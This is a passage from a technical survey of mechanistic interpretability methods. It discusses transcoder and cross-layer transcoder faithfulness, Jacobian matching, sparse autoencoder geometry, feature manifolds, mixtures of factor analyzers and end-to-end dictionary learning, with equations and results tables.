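Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, argued that the field had underestimated how large a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE with badly chosen latents can make a computation hard to follow, but it still validly describes what the activation vectors contain. A transcoder can have clear latents and a low error on its training data but compute the output differently from the layer, just as two different sorting algorithms can return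 the same list. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the requirement that the mechanisms also match. If they do not, the transcoder may give wrong answers on inputs unlike its training data.

Olah points out that there is a limit to how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's, because each transcoder has to match the model's real activations after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that always had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But his toy model shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within that one step.

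### A latent for a repeated point

The layer in the toy model computes the absolute value of each coordinate with two neurons:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate is a random number between −1 and 1 with some fixed probability, and otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on such data recovers the neurons almost exactly. Olah used a penalty that passes each latent's activity through tanh. Because tanh levels off, this penalty comes close to counting active latents. With the usual penalty on the sum of the activations, the transcoder learned duplicates.

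He then replaced a share of the inputs with one fixed point, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. Even at a share of 5%, which he chose to make the effect marginal, the transcoder gained a latent that responds to $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

The layer has no such neuron. The transcoder's ordinary latents for the first three coordinates also tilted, so they no longer responded to $\mathbf{p}$.

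A hand-built version shows what the transcoder gains and loses. In this version, the new latent has $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$ replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, with matching changes for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The latents for negative values stay the same. The table gives the first three coordinates, and the others are zero.

| Input | Layer's output | Altered transcoder's output | Active latents, faithful version | Active latents, altered version |
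|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 3 |

The altered version uses two fewer active latents on every copy of $\mathbf{p}$. If 5% of inputs are copies, this lowers L0 by 0.1. Negative values offset part of this reduction, as the last row shows. If each coordinate is active on 2% of the other inputs, they raise L0 by about 0.05, leaving a net reduction of about 0.05. The altered version also makes errors on ordinary inputs, but these are rare.

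Olah says that for a transcoder to learn such a latent when the layer has none, its training data must contain a repeated point and training must penalize activity. When he varied the share of copies and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the latent appeared. The table suggests that this is because the reduction in the loss on $\mathbf{p}$ is that product times the two latents saved, and this reduction has to outweigh the errors elsewhere.

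Here, concentrated data directly creates a false feature. All the copies lie exactly along one direction, which makes that direction dense, but the layer processes $\mathbf{p}$ like any other input. An SAE trained on the same inputs might also learn a latent for $\mathbf{p}$, which would correctly describe the data, but in a transcoder such a latent misrepresents the layer.

Language models memorize some text, so a latent for one data point is not always an error. To tell whether it is, we have to compare the transcoder with the layer it replaces.

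### Matching the Jacobian

Olah proposes comparing their Jacobians. For the first three coordinates at $\mathbf{p}$, the Jacobians of the layer and the altered transcoder are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both networks output (1, 1, 1). But a slight increase in $x_2$ changes only the second output of the layer, whereas it changes all three outputs of the transcoder.

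The Jacobian is a better basis for comparison than the raw weights, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, leaves the Jacobian unchanged. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, made from that neuron's input and output weights. Its values across many inputs therefore also show which neurons are active together.

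*Jacobian matching* adds the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss:

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the example this is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing full Jacobians for a large model at every training step would be extremely expensive. Olah instead uses the fact that the same quantity equals

$$K\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\,\|J_{\text{layer}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

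where $\mathbf{v}$ is a random vector and $K$ a constant. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length one, $K$ is the number of dimensions. In the example, the average over all directions is 2 and $K$ is 3, which again gives 6. Each training step needs only the response to a small change along a random direction, and the errors of this estimate average out over many steps.

With this term in the loss, the transcoder no longer learned the latent for $\mathbf{p}$, but the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly tilted. Other researchers use Jacobians to train SAEs whose latents have few connections, rather than to match the original layer.

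A transcoder can also lower the new term without becoming more faithful. A latent with large weights and a very negative offset can be barely active and still have a steep slope. If its activation is 0.01, it adds almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on total activity, yet it can change the Jacobian by any amount. The tanh penalty discourages this because it penalizes even weakly active latents by a more nearly fixed amount. Olah also suggests penalizing the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

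Superposition is a reason not to require the transcoder's Jacobian to match the original layer's exactly. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. When only this feature is active, all ten neurons are on, and the layer's Jacobian has ten terms. Olah expects one strong response, along the direction of the active feature, and nine weak ones caused by the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced the weak responses would be modelling interference. He therefore wants training to bring the Jacobians closer together without forcing them to be equal. He presents all of this as preliminary, with low confidence, and the evidence for this fix comes only from the toy model.

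### Jacobians of transcoders for real models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well the Jacobians agree in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They treated each Jacobian as one list of numbers and calculated the cosine between the two lists. The cosine was about 0.3 for a public transcoder.

Nearly all of this agreement came from latents that each copy a single neuron, with input and output directions close to the neuron's. These latents alone also scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored about 0.05. The copies reappeared more reliably when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared.

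A score of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own, because even a faithful transcoder should score below 1 if the layer uses superposition. The measure also favors latents that copy neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. But a latent that captured a real mechanism spread across several neurons should still add to the agreement, and the remaining latents added almost nothing.

Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each layer with its most active neurons and a learned linear correction. The replacement reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what the transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

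The other latents do capture something in the text. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder latent chosen for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the chosen neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model itself represents such phrases as separate features. They tested only very small changes, so larger interventions might give different results.

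### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder for a single layer only has to imitate one nonlinear step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, loosened this restriction with *cross-layer transcoders*. A latent in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

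where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to simplify the diagrams that researchers draw of a model's computation. A model often strengthens the same feature in several successive layers. Separate transcoders for each layer represent each repetition with a new latent, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent them all with one. In the example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with separate transcoders.

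They also describe the risk that a cross-layer transcoder matches the output by another mechanism. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. If the model does use this reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter diagram is unfaithful to the model's computation.

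*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network with known weights. The network receives four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer compares the numbers within each pair:

$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\
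g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)
\end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and four others handled cases where a pair matched. These latents wrote the second layer's output directly, so the transcoder replaced a two-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, much like a lookup table. Separate transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps, with a second-layer latent that read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

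The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut for much the same reason as in Olah's example. When the answer is yes, three neurons are active, two in the first layer and one in the second, and a single lookup latent can reproduce all three values. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, the extra write adds nothing. If it depends on the combined length of a latent's output vectors, writing vectors of length 1 to two layers gives a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2, the sum of their lengths.

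The researchers suggest adding up the lengths separately for each layer. One reader reported that this made little difference to how activity was distributed across layers in transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The tanh in the penalty may be one reason, because it makes the penalty level off as length increases.

### Evidence from language models

We don't know the true steps of a language model's computation, so the evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained in the same way, had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the top prediction came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder, but it came about equally from all layers with the separate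 transcoders.

The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The separate transcoders showed latents for words about selling and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb latents, and its diagram made the prediction look like pure memorization.

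The verb latents also responded to text other than the license, activating on 11 of 20 new passages containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control passages. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license. This is good evidence that the verb latents correspond to something Gemma can use, although a steering effect does not show that they match the model's own variables. Gemma may still recite the license mainly from memory, with the separate transcoders exaggerating the general mechanism. Separate transcoders can also be unfaithful, as Olah's example shows.

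In a preliminary result from two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that wrote more to later layers were less similar to any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the idea that the long-range connections are shortcuts, but a latent that correctly combines the work of several layers might also look unlike any single neuron.

### Do unfamiliar inputs settle the question?

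One reader thought the Boolean example would be more convincing if it included inputs for which the two mechanisms give different outputs. Such inputs are easy to find for a simplified lookup table with four latents of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each combination that gives yes. The table computes $i$ correctly on all 16 original inputs, but on (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) it gives $i = 0$, while the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$.

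This reader thought an unfaithful mechanism mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about behavior on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

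Matching outputs on any number of inputs does not prove that two mechanisms are the same, although a single mismatch proves that they differ. Someone who only wants to predict the output could use either multiplication program as a model of the other, but someone who wants to monitor or change an intermediate result needs to know which program is running.

### Checking by perturbation

When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back to the replacement model as constants and hold the attention patterns fixed, so the replacement reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence of faithfulness. They therefore also compare how the two models respond to changes in internal activations.

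The researchers removed latents one at a time and measured the effect on later latents in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the strength of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence their diagrams predicted. In a broader test, they perturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. The diagrams are therefore more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones.

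Individual cases show a similar mix of success and error. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

Some of the agreement between a diagram and the results of interventions is automatic. If a diagram shows that latent A activates latent B, which activates latent C, then with attention fixed, the transcoder's weights almost guarantee that changing A will change B. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the effects on C and on the output test the diagram. They also usually changed whole groups of latents at once and reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect, which makes the checks fairly coarse.

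Changing an early latent can also fail to reveal a skipped step. In the Boolean network, removing a lookup latent's contribution to the first layer would delete, for example, $e$ and $g$. The second layer would then no longer produce $i$, as the one-step diagram predicts. The error shows up only if one leaves the first layer's output intact and prevents the second layer from receiving it. The one-step diagram then predicts that $i$ will still be produced, but the network doesn't produce it.

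## Fitting dense regions and curves instead of directions

SAEs and transcoders describe activation vectors as sums of single directions. Some of their failures may come from using single directions rather than from relying on where the data concentrates. If activation vectors gather in clusters or along curves that the network uses, a method that fits those shapes should outperform an SAE both at describing the data and on tests that involve the network's output.

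### The shape each SAE assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which shapes the common types of SAE can pick out. It examines each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which the latent is active. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore stand for a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ largest latents are active, so the receptive fields are wedge-shaped and suit concepts that differ in angle.

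For example, suppose three equally common concepts form tight clusters along the same direction, at distances 1, 3 and 5 from the origin. A ReLU latent that fires on the middle cluster must also fire on one of its neighbours. In a TopK SAE without offsets, the same latents fire on all three clusters, because scaling an activation vector scales every latent's input by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

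The researchers scored latents by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a latent's firing that falls on the concept) with recall $R$ (the share of the concept on which it fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example, the best F1 for the middle concept is 0.67 with ReLU and 0.5 with TopK. In the researchers' own experiment, with clusters in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster far from the origin. They never exceeded 0.5 for a closer cluster that no flat boundary separated from the rest. TopK latents did rather poorly on both clusters.

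TopK SAEs also assume that every concept needs the same number of latents. When the researchers generated clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension.

Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a point $\mathbf{w}_i$ instead of a direction and computes the coefficients from squared distances:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{sparsemax}(-\lambda\,\mathbf{d}), \qquad d_i = \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}_i\|^2$$

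Sparsemax returns coefficients that add up to 1 and sets those of distant points to zero, so the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the plane. It also found a perfect latent for each part of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for a few of ten object classes in the image model DINOv2.

These scores measure how well latents match labels that the researchers chose. They would be the same if later layers ignored the clusters, so they show a better match to the data but not necessarily to the network's mechanism. Hindupur and colleagues also tested only mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general.

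*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a different design, in which a dictionary entry can span several dimensions, and measured its effect on the model's output. The design reduced absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one activates in its place. On a test with latents for the first letters of words, full absorption fell from 21.4% in the best ordinary SAE to 8.7%. The output result was less favorable, because the reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the language model's predictive performance, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary SAE.

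### How an SAE covers a curve

SAEs can approximate a curve by dividing it among many latents, as in the earlier examples of a circle and a temperature scale. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what the rest of the dictionary loses as a result. They trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Each extra latent let the SAE cut the circle into shorter arcs, with fewer latents active at a time, and the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE was using dozens of latents for the circle.

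To see when this tiling crowds out other features, they treated training as a problem of allocating $N$ latents. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

An ordinary feature needs only one latent and gains nothing from a second, so when all features are ordinary, a dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent ones. The loss on a curve may instead keep falling slowly as more latents are assigned to it, for instance as $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ latents.

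Suppose the most frequent feature is a curve of this kind and the frequencies of the others fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If the curve already has $n$ latents, another one lowers the loss in proportion to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. The first latent for feature $i$ lowers it in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation the two gains are equal, so the number of features found grows as

$$i \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

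If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent is below 1, and a growing share of the latents goes to fitting the curve as the dictionary gets larger. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents cover only about five times as many features. In one of the researchers' simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered 3 million features.

Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on both exponents. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the center. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving once the SAE had about two latents per dimension. The SAE had probably learned a set of axes, each with two opposite latents, like the pairs that represent dense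 variables. The researchers consider this the strongest argument against crowding.

Their estimate of $\alpha$, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, is less well supported. They base it on how firing frequency declines across the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs. But if each latent matches one feature, the slopes they report, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal $-(1+\alpha)$. Then $\alpha$ would be negative over the range they measured, and crowding would not occur. They also found few live latents with nearly identical directions in a Gemma Scope SAE, although heavy tiling of a low-dimensional curve should produce many. They leave the question open.

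Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs represent real curves. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations for days, years, colors and temperatures form curved shapes. They distinguished three outcomes:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve and serves as its coordinate axes.
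- In *shattering*, nearly separate sets of latents cover different stretches.
- In *dilution*, many overlapping latents share the work, with no compact group that accounts for the curve.

Dilution was the usual result. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on the same final digit in every decade, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team, gives a simpler case in which a latent for cold weather fires at one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

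Latents that share a curve need not point in similar directions, so comparing their decoder directions did not reveal the groups. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j + \sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

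The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct tendency of two latents to fire together or to exclude each other. A large positive or negative $J_{ij}$ can link latents on the same curve. This method recovered groups of latents for temperature, color and political bias, and found an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

This approach still relies only on firing patterns. Latents for two subjects that rarely appear in the same text also rarely fire together, and the couplings do not show whether a later layer reads the group as one variable.

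### A map made of regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replaced the dictionary with a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA). This statistical model, which dates from the 1990s, treats the activation vectors as coming from many overlapping Gaussian clouds:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\,C_k), \qquad C_k = W_kW_k^{\top}+\Psi$$

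Here, $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the density at $\mathbf{x}$, $\pi_k$ is the weight of region $k$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is its center. The columns of $W_k$ are the few directions in which the region stretches, and $\Psi$ adds independent noise to every coordinate. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded activation vectors, so its only goal is to describe accurately where the data is dense.

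To assign an activation vector to a region, one calculates each region's *responsibility*, the probability that the vector came from it:

$$R_k(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\pi_k\,g_k(\mathbf{x})}{p(\mathbf{x})}$$

Here $g_k$ is the Gaussian density of region $k$ alone.

A wider region can have a higher responsibility for a point than a region whose center is closer. For example, two equally weighted regions might lie on a line, one centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other at 4 with a standard deviation of 3. The point 1.8 is closer to the first center, but the second region has a responsibility of 0.56 for it.

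The MFA then describes the vector as its region's center plus an offset along the columns of $W_k$. Rotating these columns doesn't change the density, so maximizing the likelihood can determine the local subspace but not particular directions within it.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs using 100 million activation vectors from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The MFAs had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. The regions ranged from narrow ones, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, to broad ones, such as one for film genres.

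They compared MFAs with SAEs on a benchmark for locating variables that affect a model's answers. Three of its tasks concern a place's continent, language or country and come from RAVEL, the causal-editing benchmark used earlier to test SAEs with frozen parts. The fourth concerns a pointer to the correct answer's position in a multiple-choice question. As before, a trained mask selects which parts of the decomposition to change. DAS is a supervised method that learns its directions from such interventions.

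| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
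| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks, but its use of regions does not explain the whole lead. For these tests, the researchers trained new, much smaller MFAs on the benchmark's own training data, which gave the MFAs an advantage over SAEs trained on general text. On the three place variables, a single factor analysis, which treats all the data as one region, scored as well as the mixture.

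The answer-position task is better evidence for local structure. The single factor analysis reached only about 35% on this task for both models. Restricting the mask to the centers of the regions reduced the MFA's score on Gemma from 80% to 39%, so the MFA needed both the regions and the directions inside them. On Llama, however, PCA did better than the MFA, so a good description of this variable does not have to be local.

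The steering comparison also favored the MFA. The researchers moved an activation vector part of the way towards a region's center:

$$\mathbf{x}' = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$$

For SAEs, they added a multiple of a latent's direction. A language model then rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The MFA's median score was about twice the SAE's on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, though prompting the model worked better than either.

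A smaller test on one layer of Gemma suggests that this advantage depends on treating the center as a location. Moving towards a center scored 0.24 on average, but adding the center as a direction scored only 0.124, below the SAE's 0.195. At $\alpha = 0.5$, moving towards a center replaces half of the original activation vector with half of an average over texts on the chosen theme. That average contains everything those texts have in common, so a successful result does not isolate a variable that the model uses.

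Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 lowered the reconstruction error in both models but did not consistently improve steering. At layer 8 of Llama, the MFA's reconstruction error was about a sixth of the SAE's, yet this was the one layer where the MFA had no steering advantage.

### The order of features and what reads it

Even a complete list of regions or directions can leave out how they are arranged, which the network needs. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel argues that if someone rebuilt an activation space knowing only what every feature is and when it is active, and placed the feature directions arbitrarily, the model could use the rebuilt space less well. His main example is an earlier finding that language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, in order.

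The order of the days could be useful for computation. If the seven days are in order and equally spaced around a circle, a layer can add three days to any of them with the same rotation, which takes one two-by-two matrix. If we shuffle the days among the seven points, their names and firing patterns stay the same, but only 42 of the 5,040 possible arrangements allow a single matrix to add three days. Seven perpendicular directions would work in any order, but they take up seven dimensions instead of two.

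Mendel thinks such structure is common, and that researchers found the circles first because they are easy to see and people already knew to look for them. He also notes that two-dimensional maps of SAE latents show rich patterns, though he would expect them to look random if the list of features were complete. That evidence is weaker, because related subjects would form patterns even if the network didn't use their arrangement.

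He acknowledges this gap and, like Chughtai and Bushnaq, holds that the data contains far more structure than a model uses. He imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences measures their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near those about other boats and those about other blue things. An SAE might do well on the resulting clusters, even though they follow only from how the space measures meaning. He therefore suggests training networks to carry out known logical circuits and checking whether SAEs help recover those circuits.

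Experiments in language models show that position along a curve can affect the output. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama's activations from the average for one day to the average for the next, the predicted probabilities changed smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared two ways of moving activations between such averages to make a model's predictions follow a chosen distribution of numbers. Moving in a straight line pushed the predictions far from any distribution of the intended width, while moving along the fitted curve kept them much closer.

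This is a real advantage of fitting the curve, because the two routes differ in their effect on the network as well as in how well they describe the data. The difference in effect could arise simply because the curved path stays among activation vectors that the model normally produces. We can't tell from the comparison which operations the later layers perform on the curve, and Goodfire's researchers accept that finding the geometry is "only half the battle" without knowing those operations.

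*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model decides where to break a line of text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, and it represents this count along a rippled curve that occupies only a few dimensions. The ripples keep different counts distinguishable without giving each one its own dimension. Several parts of the model work together to build and transform the curve, and the geometry made some steps easier to understand, such as detecting that the line is about to end. But the researchers conclude that a set of discrete features can sometimes describe the same computation equally well. The evidence about mechanism here came from following how the model's components change the count, and it does not depend on choosing the curve over the features.

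## Finding features from downstream effects and from weights

Researchers usually choose features from the activations, then check whether the network uses them. They can instead use information about the network's computation to search for features. Some methods get this information from how later layers respond, and others from the weights.

### Training an SAE on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what an SAE has to preserve. They replaced an activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model's frozen later layers process it, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones:

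$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y}) + \phi\,\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the model's original next-token probabilities, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ lists its probabilities with the SAE in place, and $\mathbf{c}$ lists the SAE's coefficients. The loss has no term for the activation vector itself. An SAE trained on this loss would ignore $x_1$ in the two-activation network near the start, and it would need only one latent, along the readout direction, for the network that computes $x^2$.

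However, a model can produce the same output through different intermediate activations. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and the network outputs their sum. If the SAE turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the output is still 1, but it now comes from the other neuron. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 small. SAEs trained only on the output changed the activations in every later layer much more than ordinary SAEs did. Their latents also differed a good deal between random seeds, which suggests that many dictionaries produce the same predictions through different activations.

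Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also penalized squared changes in the activations of all later layers. In the two-neuron example, this penalty would add a squared distance of 2 at the next layer. The table compares SAEs that all started with 46,080 latents and worsened GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts.

| Layer | Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use |
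|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | activations | 73.5 | 41,000 |
| 2 | output | 33.4 | 22,000 |
| 2 | output and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 |
| 6 | activations | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| 6 | output | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| 6 | output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 |
| 10 | activations | 162.7 | 33,000 |
| 10 | output | 62.3 | 25,000 |
| 10 | output and later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 |

For predictions of the same quality, the new SAEs needed 47–62% fewer active latents per token and 15–56% fewer latents overall. This suggests, though only roughly, that about half of the latents an ordinary SAE activates on a token are unnecessary for that quality. The dictionaries contain different directions, so one new latent may replace several old ones that each had some effect on the output.

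Part of the reduction seems to come from less feature splitting. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.17 higher in the ordinary SAE for layer 6 than in the output-only SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the other version. The ordinary SAE may therefore draw finer distinctions than the predictions require.

The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Giving ordinary SAEs twice as much data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap. Training on the output also means that the output can no longer serve as an independent check on the dictionary, which Bricken and colleagues valued. Braun and colleagues reply that explaining the model's performance is the goal, so optimizing for it directly makes sense. But when Lee and Heimersheim tested single latents, they found no clear advantage for SAEs trained this way.

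### Sparse connections between latents

The output-based loss does not make it any easier to see how one feature produces another. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs at once, one on the input $\mathbf{x}$ of a feedforward layer and one on its output $\mathbf{y}$, and penalized the connections between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

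The entry $J_{ij}$ is the response of output latent $i$ to a small change in input latent $j$, and $k$ is the number of active latents in each SAE. This method keeps the original layer in place, and the penalty favors latents with few connections between them through that layer. Jacobian matching instead compares a transcoder's derivatives with those of the layer it replaces.

This can distinguish dictionaries that describe the activations equally well. Suppose a layer doubles $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. The Jacobian is the first matrix below if both SAEs have latents along the axes, and the second if both have latents along the diagonals.

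$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The absolute values add up to 3 for the axes and 4 for the diagonals, so the penalty favors the variables that the layer treats separately. If the layer doubled both variables, the two sums would be equal, and the penalty would not favor the axes over the diagonals.

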